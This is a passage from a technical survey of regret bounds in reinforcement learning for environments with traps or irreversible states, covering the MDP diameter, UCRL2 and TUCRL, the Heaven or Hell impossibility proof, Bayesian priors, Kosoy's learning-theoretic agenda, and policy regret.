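UCRL2 takes $S$ and $A$ as inputs but not $D$, so it runs the same way on an MDP with a trap. Its calculations don't show the user that the theorem no longer applies.

The proof uses the diameter $D$ to bound how much expected reward a learner can lose by being in the wrong state. Let $u(s)$ be the largest expected total reward over a given number of rounds, starting from state $s$ in the most favourable plausible model. A learner in state $s'$ can reach any other state $s''$ in at most $D$ rounds on average, and then behave as if it had started there. The reward in each round is at most 1, so the trip reduces the learner's expected total reward by at most $D$, and $u(s')$ is at least $u(s'') - D$. This holds for every pair of states, so the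 values of any two states differ by at most $D$.

The rest of the proof adds up errors. After $N$ tries of an action, its estimated transition probabilities may be wrong by a total of order $\sqrt{S/N}$. Ending up in a worse state than expected loses at most $D$ in reward, so the expected loss from one more try is of order $D\sqrt{S/N}$. Summing $1/\sqrt{N}$ over all the rounds and all $SA$ pairs of states and actions gives order $\sqrt{SAT}$, and multiplying by $D\sqrt{S}$ gives a total loss of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$. The argument fails at its first step for the machine that nobody can repair, because no policy goes from Broken to Running, and the difference in value between the two states is the number of rounds left.

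Some dependence on $D$, and so on the time needed to recover, is unavoidable, and a tighter proof could not remove it. Jaksch and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is an MDP with diameter $D$ on which its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. The result requires at least 10 states and 10 actions, a diameter of at least $20\log_A S$, and a horizon of at least $DSA$. With 10 states, 10 actions and a million rounds, the bound is 671 for a diameter of 20 and 6,708 for a diameter of 2,000. This lower bound grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{D}$, while the upper bound grows in proportion to $D$.

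### How a slow escape turns into a trap

A two-state problem shows how the diameter grows as recovery becomes harder. In the state Good, one action gives a reward of 1 and stays there, and the other leads to Bad. In Bad, both actions give a reward of 0, and each round returns the learner to Good with probability $p$. Returning takes $1/p$ rounds on average, so the diameter is $1/p$. A larger MDP containing such a state would have a diameter of at least $1/p$.

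The table gives the upper bound for $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ without its constant and logarithm.

| Escape probability $p$ | Average escape time | $DS\sqrt{AT}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 rounds | 28,284 |
| 0.01 | 100 rounds | 282,843 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 rounds | 2,828,427 |
| 0 | never | none |

Regret cannot exceed 1,000,000 here, because the reward in each round is at most 1. The bound exceeds this maximum when $D$ is above about 354, which happens when the escape probability $p$ is below about 0.0028. If $p$ is 0, Bad is a trap, the diameter is infinite, and the theorem does not apply.

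These figures understate the bound because they omit its constant and logarithm, which together multiply it by about 146 when $\delta = 0.01$. With them included, the bound exceeds a million once $D$ is above 2.4, so a state that takes three rounds on average to leave makes the proven guarantee uninformative at this horizon. A longer horizon helps, but the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given average regret grows roughly with the square of $D$.

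Regret can be tolerable even when the guarantee is empty. With $p = 0.001$, a learner that falls into Bad once loses about 1,000 units out of a million, which is bearable in many applications. It is more dangerous to assume that a learner can recover in time because the MDP is communicating. If $p$ is one in ten million, the MDP is still communicating and the theorem still holds, but a learner that falls into Bad has less than a 10% chance of getting out within a million rounds, so Bad is effectively a trap. "Communicating" means that escape is possible, however long it takes, so a reader needs to compare $D$ with the horizon to judge whether recovery is realistic.

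### Ergodic, communicating and weakly communicating MDPs

Theorems for runs without resets usually apply to a class of MDPs defined by which states the learner can reach from which others. The last column below shows what change to the machine would put it in each class.

| Class | Requirement | Version of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every policy keeps returning to every state | It stalls and breaks at random whatever the learner does, and a repair always follows |
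| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second | Broken has a "repair" action that leads to Running |
| Weakly communicating | As for communicating, except for states that every policy eventually leaves for good | The repairable machine starts in a state called Unpacking, which it leaves once |
| Multichain | None | The original machine, with no repair |

The ergodic class is the narrowest. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls the condition "quite restrictive", since it has to hold for every policy. In a "unichain" MDP, each policy settles into a single group of states. Every ergodic MDP is unichain, and every unichain MDP is weakly communicating.

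Weak communication allows irreversibility only in a narrow sense. The learner can't return to Unpacking, but every policy eventually leaves it, so leaving is not a mistake that a better learner would have avoided. The learner may permanently lose some reward while there, but its long-run average reward does not suffer.

In a weakly communicating MDP, the best long-run average reward is the same from every state, so the class excludes traps by definition. The original machine is not weakly communicating because it can stay in either Running or Broken forever, with average rewards of 1 and 0.

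An MDP can be weakly communicating and still allow permanent failure. Suppose that every action, including "steady", has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the machine through wear. Every policy then eventually leaves Running for good, which makes the MDP weakly communicating. The best long-run average reward $g^*$ is now 0, because every policy ends in Broken. A learner that breaks the machine in round 4, after earning 3, has a regret of −3. A careful learner earns close to a million in a million rounds, so its regret is close to minus a million. Both satisfy any regret bound above zero, so the bound does not distinguish the careful learner from the careless one. A reader who sees "weakly communicating" should therefore also check the value of $g^*$.

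A more direct test than working out the class is to check whether each state in the model is "escapable". Baumann and colleagues call a state escapable if the agent can leave it and reach the states in which the optimal policy settles. Their example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk on every trip that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe route 80, so the direct route looks better on a single trip. But a robot that always takes it makes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, earning about 8,900 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total after 112 trips and keeps earning. The state "destroyed" isn't escapable, so the robot's problem falls outside the theorems for communicating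 and weakly communicating MDPs.

### States that the learner can never enter

The diameter can also be infinite for a harmless reason. Designers often define the state space as every combination of a state's parts, and some of those combinations never occur. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of a standard taxi simulation in which 100 of the 500 states are unreachable from any starting position. These states make $D$ infinite even though the taxi is in no danger.

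Optimistic algorithms such as UCRL2 perform badly when the model includes unreachable states. They assign the highest possible reward to a state they have never seen, and they keep trying to reach it because no finite amount of data can prove that the chance of getting there is exactly zero. In the taxi experiment by Fruit and colleagues, such an algorithm's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds as long as the unreachable states were in the model.

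Their algorithm, TUCRL (truncated upper-confidence reinforcement learning), provisionally stops trying to reach such states. Once the learner has tried an action in some state more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times by round $t$, it assumes that taking that action there cannot lead to a state it has never seen. With $S = 3$ states and $A = 2$ actions, the threshold at round 1,000,000 is about 408 tries. Because the threshold rises with $t$, the algorithm from time to time treats such moves as possible again. TUCRL's regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, and its bound uses the diameter of only the part of the MDP where the learner can move around. That diameter is finite.

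TUCRL's guarantee assumes recovery, although the abstract describes the algorithm as able to explore efficiently in any finite MDP without prior knowledge. For multichain MDPs, Assumption 1 requires that the learner can return to its start state from every state it can reach. The original machine violates this if the learner starts in Running, because it can get to Broken and can't return. A learner that starts in Broken satisfies the assumption and has zero regret, since Broken is the only state it can reach. TUCRL thus handles MDPs with states the learner can't reach, but not those where it can leave its start state and be unable to return. Fruit and colleagues list a weaker condition on the start state as an open problem.

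The TUCRL paper also proves that other algorithms face the same trade-off that leads TUCRL to make repeated attempts. In its example, one action leads to a better state with an unknown probability $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, that action is the right choice and the best average reward is 1. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the other action is right and the best average reward is 1/2. A learner that stops trying the uncertain action early does badly when $\varepsilon$ is small but positive, while one that keeps trying it loses reward when $\varepsilon$ is zero. No algorithm can both start to do well within a time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is positive and keep its regret down to a power of $\ln T$ when $\varepsilon$ is zero. TUCRL makes on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ such attempts over a run. This is sensible if the unseen state is either unreachable or better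 than the known ones. It would be a poor policy if the unseen state could be a bad one that the learner can't leave, and a learner that has never been there can't tell which it is.

### What theorems from 2026 assume

Research since UCRL2 has tightened regret bounds a great deal but weakened the recovery assumption only a little. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) state in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* that without resets, sublinear regret needs an extra structural assumption, such as a communicating MDP. They define average-reward regret only for weakly communicating MDPs, so the assumption is part of the definition.

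Much of the recent work replaces the diameter with the bias span, the largest difference in long-run total reward between two start states. The span is never larger than the diameter, and it stays finite in weakly communicating MDPs where the diameter is infinite. With a trap, the difference in total reward between starting inside it and starting outside it would keep growing every round, so using the span does not extend the guarantee to traps.

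The main advance by Zamir and colleagues is to shorten the horizon needed for a bound to reach the best possible rate. In their comparison, an algorithm that Boone and Zhang published in 2024 needs a horizon of order $h^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$, where $h$ is the span. For 3 states, 2 actions and a span of 10, that is about $10^{35}$ rounds. Their own algorithm that works without advance knowledge of the span needs $h^2S^3A$, or 5,400 rounds. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms. They also show that regret can be nearly constant in $T$ when each action has only one possible outcome. The machine is of this kind, but the result doesn't cover it unless someone adds a "repair" action. The same paper bounds a second kind of regret that needs no assumption about recovery, because it makes the comparison from the state the learner has already reached.

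Resets also remain common. Chen and colleagues introduce discounted and episodic MDPs as the two basic models at the start of their monograph, and their chapter on online reinforcement learning includes UCBVI and an improved successor.

Some work on safety also assumes recovery. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) study constrained MDPs, in which the learner must also keep a second long-run average above a set level. They motivate the problem with cars that collide, robots that damage their surroundings and medical decisions that harm patients. Their theorem bounds both the regret and the total constraint violation by order $T^{2/3}$, but it requires a weakly communicating MDP and several other conditions. An MDP does not meet that requirement if a crash can end the car's service for good and a careful driver could avoid crashing indefinitely.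 They discuss dropping the requirement and report that the duality result their proof uses may fail for multichain MDPs.

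## Why no learner can find traps safely by trial alone

Jaksch and colleagues proposed finite diameter as a plausible requirement for regret bounds. A short proof with two possible worlds and one decision shows that some requirement of this kind is unavoidable when a learner can find out what its actions do only by taking them.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

In Plaut and colleagues' "Heaven or Hell" problem, a learner starts in one of two possible worlds and chooses between two actions. In the first world, action 1 leads to Heaven, where every later round gives a reward of 1, and action 2 leads to Hell, where every later round gives a reward of 0. In the second world, the two actions are swapped. The first round gives no reward in either world, and the learner can never leave Heaven or Hell.

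Let $q$ be the probability that the learner picks action 1 in round 1. It has seen nothing yet that could tell the worlds apart, so $q$ is the same in both. The best policy earns $T-1$ in either world. The learner earns $T-1$ if it reaches Heaven and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected regret in the two worlds is

$$R^{(1)} = (1-q)(T-1), \qquad R^{(2)} = q(T-1)$$

The regrets in the two worlds add up to $T-1$ for every $q$, so at least one of them is at least $(T-1)/2$, or 499.5 over 1,000 rounds. This bound grows linearly with $T$, so no learner is no-regret in both worlds.

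After round 1 all actions have the same effect, so nothing the learner does then can help. Full feedback would reveal what the other action does, but only after the first choice. Randomising makes low regret possible against arbitrary losses, but here the best the learner can do is toss a fair coin, which gives an expected regret of $(T-1)/2$ in each world. In at least one of the worlds the learner enters Hell with probability 1/2 or more, so no regret bound below $T-1$ can hold in both worlds with probability above 1/2.

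Either world would be easy by itself. For example, a program that always picks action 1 has zero regret in the first world. The proof shows that no single guarantee can cover both worlds. Plaut and colleagues explain that the learner can't neglect an untried action, because it might lead to paradise, but can't risk trying it either, because it might lead to disaster.

A learner can have linear regret without ending up in Hell. Suppose a third action, "wait", gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the learner in the start state. A learner that always waits never enters Hell. Over 1,000 rounds it earns 900, while the best policy earns 999, so its regret is 99 and grows by 0.1 per round. Guessing is worse, since it earns an average of only 0.5 per remaining round across the two worlds. Every learner therefore has a regret of at least $0.1T-1$ in one of the worlds. A learner incurs regret by refusing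 to guess as well as by guessing wrong, so readers of an impossibility theorem should check which of the two it describes.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the learner has no prior information that favours one world, no warning signs and no help. If the designer could rule out the second world, the learner would pick action 1 and have no regret.

A warning sign helps in proportion to its accuracy. If a sign in the start state points to the right action 99% of the time, a learner that follows it has an expected regret of $0.01(T-1)$, or about 10 over 1,000 rounds. This is much lower than without the sign, but it still grows linearly with $T$.

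Repeated signs can make the regret sublinear. Suppose the learner may wait in the start state and sees a new, independent sign each round, which is right 90% of the time. After 27 signs, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most $0.6^{27}$, about one in a million. Over a million rounds, the learner's expected regret is therefore at most about 28, with up to 27 units from waiting and about one from the risk of a wrong choice. The number of signs it needs grows only with $\ln T$. So a problem can allow sublinear regret even if it contains a trap as permanent as Hell. Heaven or Hell is difficult because the learner can get evidence about an action only by taking it.

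In the Heaven or Hell problem, a mentor who knows the right action reduces the regret to zero with one answer. Plaut and colleagues say that their own method is not immune to this problem. They add a mentor because the learner could not solve it alone.

### Related results from 2026

Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, give almost the same example for robust control, where a planner has a set of possible transition models and wants a policy that performs well under the worst of them. Their main theorem states that any policy with sublinear expected regret under every model in the set is optimal by this worst-case criterion. The example shows that a policy with such regret may not exist.

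The example uses two models, each with an initial state and two absorbing states, which the learner can never leave. One absorbing state gives a reward of 1 per round and the other gives 0, and the two models swap which action leads to which state. Let $b$ be the probability of whichever action the learner is less likely to take first. Wang and Si prove that under the worse model, average regret per round approaches $1-b$, which is at least 1/2. They measure regret against $T$ instead of $T-1$, which adds 1 to the total but doesn't change the limit.

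Wang and Si say the learner fails because it visits the initial state only once and so has no opportunity to learn the right action. This seems to be only part of the reason, because in the version with a "wait" action, the learner can spend every round in the initial state and still learn nothing about the other two actions. They avoid the problem by assuming weak communication, which excludes both versions.

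Chen (2026), in *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State*, studies a decision maker who serves a stream of requests from a limited budget. Each decision also changes a state, such as a customer's trust in a retailer, that affects later rewards. Chen measures regret against the value of a linear program, which no policy can exceed on average. One of the conditions for low regret is irreducibility, which requires that every state used by the program's optimal solution can be reached from every other under that solution.

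Without irreducibility, Chen constructs an instance in which every policy falls short of the benchmark by at least $T/4$, for every horizon of two rounds or more. The decision maker knows the transition probabilities and how often each kind of request arrives, so ignorance can't be the cause. The shortfall grows linearly, as in Heaven or Hell, but here it arises because the benchmark's solution divides time among states in proportions that no actual run can reproduce.

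A second result in the paper is closer to Heaven or Hell. Here the learner doesn't know the distribution of requests. Chen describes two possible distributions that call for steering the system into different groups of states, and the learner can't tell them apart soon enough. Every policy then has linear regret under at least one of them, even though irreducibility holds under both. If the learner is told which group to aim for and how to get there with little loss, its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$. The learner in this example does receive evidence, but too late, so an impossibility proof doesn't require a complete absence of warning signs.

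### Recoverability in general environments

A positive result can avoid these examples with few assumptions. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) drop the assumption that the environment is an MDP, so what happens next may depend on the whole history, and the learner may see only part of the situation. They assume instead that the true environment belongs to a countable list and that the learner initially gives each environment on the list a positive probability.

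Thompson sampling works by drawing one environment at random according to the learner's current beliefs. The learner follows the best policy for that environment for a while, updates its beliefs and draws again. It has sublinear regret if the true environment is recoverable, meaning that

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\!\left[V^*_t\right]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\!\left[V^*_t\right]\right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t\to\infty$$

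Here $V^*_t$ is the best value the learner can still obtain from round $t$ onwards, on a scale from 0 to 1 and with later rewards discounted. The first expectation is for a learner that has followed the best policy $\pi^*$ up to round $t$, and the second is for one that has followed some other policy $\pi$. Under this condition, even after the worst possible behaviour, a learner that switches to the best policy at a late enough round loses almost nothing from then on. Heaven or Hell does not meet the condition, because the difference stays at 1 after a visit to Hell.

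The strictness of the condition depends on the discounting. In the earlier problem with the states Good and Bad, suppose the escape probability is 0.1 and each round counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. The best value from Good is 1 and from Bad about 0.91, and the worst policy spends about 91% of its time in Bad. The difference in the formula then settles at about 0.08 instead of going to zero, even though escape takes only ten rounds on average. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this common form of discounting makes recoverability a very strong condition. If the learner instead looks further ahead as time passes, a ten-round delay matters less and less, and the same problem becomes recoverable. Their theorem allows this as long as the learner's planning horizon grows more slowly than $t$.

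The theorem gives no rate, so a reader can't use it to calculate the regret after a million rounds. Without recoverability, Thompson sampling is only asymptotically optimal, which measures the learner's performance from wherever its past actions have left it.

Recoverability may also be rare outside laboratories. AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that traps are especially common where a learner deals with other agents, because those agents remember what happened. If nothing can erase their memory, no sequence of actions can restore the earlier situation.

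### Priors that contain traps

One response is to require low regret on average rather than in every possible world. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each world it considers possible, and its Bayesian regret is its regret averaged over that prior. If the prior gives the first world in Heaven or Hell a probability of 0.99, the learner should pick action 1, and its Bayesian regret is $0.01(T-1)$. This grows linearly in $T$, as it would under any prior that gives both worlds a positive probability.

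Kosoy calls a prior learnable if some algorithm's average Bayesian regret goes to zero as the learner plans further ahead. She argues that a prior containing traps is in general unlearnable. Her main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Those environments include pairs like the two in Heaven or Hell, so AIXI satisfies no regret bound over them. Some priors with traps are still learnable, such as one over the two worlds in the example with repeated signs, where the learner can gather enough evidence safely.

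If the prior is unlearnable, the natural remaining target is Bayes-optimality, which means earning the highest expected total reward given the prior. This target is attainable in principle for any prior, because the learner is no longer compared with a policy chosen with knowledge of which world is real. In Heaven or Hell, a Bayes-optimal learner picks the action more likely to lead to Heaven.

Whether a choice counts as a trap depends on how the modeller divides uncertainty between the learner's ignorance and chance in the environment. If the two equally likely worlds are replaced by a single world in which a fair coin, tossed after the learner has chosen, decides which action leads to Heaven, the learner still has an even chance of spending eternity in Hell. But its expected regret falls from $(T-1)/2$ to 0, because the best policy for this single world can't foresee the toss either. Kosoy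 has made this point in discussing her programme.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* doesn't present Bayes-optimality as a complete answer. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, from the same tradition, uses the same pair of worlds and concludes that learning theory has no good model of what an agent should do where traps may exist. It concludes the same about infra-Bayesianism, a variant in which the agent works with sets of probability distributions instead of a single one.

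### Why the Bayes-optimal policy is hard to compute

According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard when traps are possible, even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. This means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that no one has been able to solve quickly, including some in scheduling. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

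A control panel with $n$ switches shows where the difficulty comes from. The learner sets the switches up or down in a fixed order and can't go back. The prior gives equal probability to each hypothesis in a set. Under each hypothesis, three different switches each have one setting that leads straight to Heaven, for instance switch 2 up, switch 5 down and switch 9 up. If the learner chooses none of these settings, the last switch leads to Hell.

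If the learner knew which hypothesis was true, it could easily reach Heaven, because one correct switch is enough. But it doesn't know, and until it reaches Heaven it sees only the next switch, so its plan is just a list of $n$ settings. The probability of reaching Heaven is the share of hypotheses that the list satisfies. Deciding whether some list satisfies all of them is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

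A learner can reach Heaven with probability 7/8 by tossing a coin to set each switch, because it misses all three settings of a given hypothesis with probability 1/8. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that, unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to beat 7/8 by any fixed margin, even when a perfect list exists.

Suppose the last switch leads back to the first one instead of to Hell. The learner can set every switch up on the first pass and down on the second. Every hypothesis names at least one "up" or one "down", so the learner reaches Heaven within $2n$ rounds, or 100 rounds for 50 switches, however many hypotheses there are. The best list is as hard to find as before, but the learner can now reach Heaven without it.

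The hardness claim is about computing time and is separate from the claim that such priors are unlearnable. A learner with unlimited computing power could follow the Bayes-optimal policy and would still have linear regret in Heaven or Hell. The hardness claim also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that planning is hard for the particular prior someone intends to use. Nor does it rule out algorithms that guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible result, and Kosoy lists the search for them among her research directions.

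### When the prior itself is the danger

Even with unlimited computing power, a Bayes-optimal learner is only as safe as its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) demonstrates this with a "dogmatic prior", which gives most of its weight to the hypothesis that any departure from one particular policy leads to Hell.

Suppose a learner's current habit earns 0.02 per round, and its prior assigns probability 0.99 to the hypothesis that departing from this habit even once leads to a reward of 0 forever. Departing can earn at most 1 per round, and only if the hypothesis is false, so its expected value is at most 0.01 per round and the learner keeps to its habit. While it does so, the hypothesis predicts the same observations as the alternatives, so its probability stays at 0.99. The learner therefore never finds out whether other behaviour would earn more,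 though it might earn fifty times as much.

Leike and Hutter prove a general version of this for AIXI. For any computable policy, there is a prior under which AIXI follows that policy for as long as its expected future reward stays above a small threshold. The prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability, so it doesn't rule out the true one. AIXI favours environments with short descriptions, but what counts as short depends on the programming language, and a suitable choice of language produces such a prior.

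A prior can be wrong in the other direction too. A learner that is nearly certain that "force" repairs the stalled machine will choose it and break the machine, and that choice is also Bayes-optimal. We therefore can't judge whether a Bayes-optimal system is safe without examining its prior.

Dogmatic priors are deliberately perverse, so the theorem shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. Kosoy suspects that the problem is wider. She said that Bayesian agents with simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds for this reason, a problem she called "Bayesian paranoia". For example, an agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm leads to Hell will never lift it, so it will never learn otherwise.

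### The dispute over keeping regret bounds

Kosoy concludes that Bayes-optimality can't replace guarantees that hold in each individual environment, which she calls frequentist guarantees. Regret bounds are the most common kind. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives several reasons for keeping such guarantees. Kosoy defines an agent as having learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact, so a theory of learning has to establish which facts an agent can learn and how much data it needs. This matters for AI safety because a system meant to learn human values has to do so within a practical time.

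Her second reason is that a Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible universes, but we live in only one. Without a further guarantee, it is unclear why such an agent should do well in ours. She also points out that natural selection favoured people who could gather berries and escape from lions, yet their descendants write software and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that intelligence comes with some guarantee that holds across very different environments.

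In an online discussion of an earlier version of the programme, one critic proposed giving up asymptotic guarantees and choosing a good prior instead. The critic argued that such guarantees suit bounded problems but fail for decisions that steer a whole civilisation. The critic also suggested a simpler explanation of human success, that many priors arose during evolution and one that fits our world survived. This weakens the argument from evolution but does not explain why a simple prior that fits our world exists at all.

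Kosoy and the critic also disagreed about how people avoid traps. Kosoy suggested that the environment is fairly forgiving, because a small group can seldom do irreversible damage to everyone. Human history would then resemble learning in episodes, with each life as one episode. She added that this is not reassuring about advanced AI. The critic replied that people avoid some traps by thinking ahead, citing nuclear deterrence and the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals. Kosoy answered that governments acted on those chemicals only after some of the damage was visible.

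Kosoy wanted to describe mathematically the environments in which an agent always learns enough from earlier, safer experience to deal with a trap before reaching it. She thought people already know enough to see that nuclear war is a bad idea without starting one. In her delegation algorithm, a human adviser supplies some of the knowledge the agent needs to deal with traps. The critic did not object to the research but doubted that our world is such an environment, and therefore doubted that an algorithm whose guarantees hold only in such environments would be safe to run in it.

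The critic's strongest example was a learner that assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial. If it uses Thompson sampling, it acts on that hypothesis in 5% of its draws. Unless other evidence changes its beliefs, it is more likely than not to have started a war after 14 draws. The example is a stronger objection to Thompson sampling than to Bayes-optimality, because a Bayes-optimal learner would weigh the 5% chance that war is beneficial against the 95% chance that it isn't, and could decide never to start one.

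Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first. She reasoned that its initial policy leans towards the more likely hypothesis, that war is harmful, and so loses value much faster if the pro-war hypothesis is true. The agent would then be left with the hypothesis that war is harmful and would not start a war. She thought this could perhaps be formalised but offered no proof.

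## Checking whose past the comparison uses

Some regret bounds hold even in problems that contain traps, without contradicting the Heaven or Hell proof, because their comparator has no past of its own. In each round, the comparator starts from the situation that the learner's choices have created, so lasting damage raises the learner's and the comparator's totals equally and cancels out of the regret.

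### A broken machine with a regret of 1

One change to the original five-round table shows this. Suppose A and B are two ways of running a machine, and playing B in round 1 breaks it, so every later loss is 1 whatever the learner does. The learner makes the same choices as before.

| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Learner plays | Learner's loss | Loss from playing A since round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
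| 1 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | A | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | | 5 | 2 |

The learner's total loss is 5, and A's total on the losses that occurred is 4, so the regret is 1, just as it was when nothing broke. But a learner that had played A from the start would have kept the machine working and lost only 2, so the true shortfall is 3.

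The gap between the regret and the true shortfall grows with the horizon. Suppose the intact machine repeats the same five rounds of losses 200 times, and B is dangerous only in round 1. Over the 1,000 rounds, the learner that breaks the machine loses 1,000. A's realised losses total 999, so the regret is 1. Playing A from the start would have lost 400, so the true shortfall is 600. The regret stays at 1 for any horizon, which makes this learner no-regret, while the shortfall grows by an average of 0.6 per round.

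Ordinary regret can rank two learners in the wrong order. Suppose another learner plays A in round 1 and later makes ten avoidable mistakes, each adding 1 to its loss. Its total loss is 410 and its regret is 10, while the learner that broke the machine has a total loss of 1,000 and a regret of 1.

Hedge's regret bound still holds in this example. The bound is 18.6 for two actions and 1,000 rounds, and its proof works for any sequence of losses, including one that depends on the learner's earlier choices. But Hedge starts with equal weights, so in half of all runs it breaks the machine. On average it loses about 300 more than a learner that always plays A.

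Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in a footnote to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that standard online learning lets the inputs depend on the agent's earlier actions, but always scores the best policy on the same inputs that the agent received. So a theorem that covers adaptive adversaries may still not account for lasting damage.

### Policy regret

To give the comparator its own past, one has to write down what would have happened if the learner had acted differently. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, do this by making each loss a function of all the actions so far. If the learner's actions are $X_1, \dots, X_t$, its loss in round $t$ is $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)$. Ordinary regret is then

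$$\max_{y}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t) - f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},\,y)\right]$$

and policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

The first formula replaces only the latest action with $y$ and keeps the learner's earlier actions. The second replaces every action with $y$. For the broken machine over five rounds, the first gives 1 and the second gives 3. The two are equal when the adversary is oblivious, because earlier actions then don't affect the losses.

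Arora and colleagues point out that the first formula describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary reacts to the learner's actual moves while the learner secretly makes other ones. The formula also lets an algorithm achieve low regret by increasing the comparator's loss instead of reducing its own, which they describe as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

A small example shows how much the two measures can differ. Running a machine at normal speed (A) has a loss of 0.4. Running it too fast (B) has no loss in that round but makes the next round's loss 1, whatever the learner does. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that always plays A loses 400, and one that always plays B loses 999.

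| Learner | Total loss | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Always B | 999 | 0 | 599 |

The careful learner has high ordinary regret because B would have had no loss in any single round when the learner had just played A. The careless learner has none because by round 2 its behaviour has made both actions equally bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether having no policy regret implies having no ordinary regret, and the first row of the table shows that in general it doesn't.

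Other variants of regret have the same defect. Internal regret and swap regret measure how much the learner would have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, but their usual definitions also hold the learner's actual past fixed. Arora and colleagues define policy versions of these too.

Policy regret is the more meaningful measure here, but low policy regret is much harder to guarantee. Arora and colleagues prove that for every learner, some adaptive adversary makes policy regret grow linearly. Let $p$ be the probability of the learner's most likely first action. The adversary sets every loss after round 1 to 1 if the learner began with that action, and to 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is $p(T-1)$, while playing any other action throughout would incur no loss. With two actions, $p$ is at least 1/2, so over 1,000 rounds the policy regret is at least 499.5, the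 same figure as in Heaven or Hell. The ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in every round.

Linear policy regret does not always mean that the learner has done permanent damage. In another of their examples, the adversary copies Exp3's calculations and sets each arm's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 will play it. Exp3's probabilities converge to equal shares, so with 10 arms it keeps losing about 0.1 per round. If a learner stuck to any one arm, that arm's loss would shrink, because the copied calculations would favour the other arms. Exp3 could lower its losses this way at any time, but its rule never makes it stay with one arm.

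### Damage that wears off

Policy regret can be sublinear if the adversary's memory is limited. An adversary is $m$-memory-bounded if the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the previous $m$ actions. An oblivious adversary has $m = 0$.

This condition excludes permanent damage, because after playing A for $m$ rounds in a row, the learner faces the same losses as if it had played A all along. The broken machine violates the condition for every fixed $m$, because the choice in round 1 still affects the loss in round $T$. If a mechanic always repaired the machine after ten rounds, $m$ would be 10.

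Bounded memory thus rules out irreversible outcomes, as a finite diameter does in an MDP. It is stronger in one respect, because repeating any action for long enough clears the effects of the past, whereas a learner in a communicating MDP may have to discover which actions lead out of a bad state. Arora and colleagues compare their condition with an earlier assumption by Ryabko and Hutter that the environment permits rapid recovery from mistakes.

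Their method turns an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret. It divides the run into batches of $\tau$ rounds, where $\tau$ is larger than $m$. The algorithm picks one action per batch, plays it throughout, and then receives the average loss of the batch as if it were the loss of a single round. If the original algorithm's regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, the policy regret of the new one is at most

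$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

The first term is the original algorithm's regret over $T/\tau$ batches, multiplied by $\tau$ because each batch lasts $\tau$ rounds. The second covers the first $m$ rounds of every batch, when the losses may still reflect the previous batch's action. The third covers any rounds left over at the end.

Longer batches shrink the second term but increase the first. For Exp3, Arora and colleagues choose a batch size that gives a bound of order $T^{2/3}$. With two actions, a million rounds and $m = 1$, each batch lasts about 47 rounds and the bound is about 42,700. This is nearly 14 times the bound on Exp3's ordinary regret that they start from, but still only 0.043 per round.

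The bound gets worse as damage lasts longer. With the same batches and $m = 46$, it exceeds a million, the highest possible regret. If $m$ is known in advance, the learner can use longer batches. With 955 rounds per batch, the bound falls to about 145,000. For damage that lasts the whole run, a batch would have to be longer than the run.

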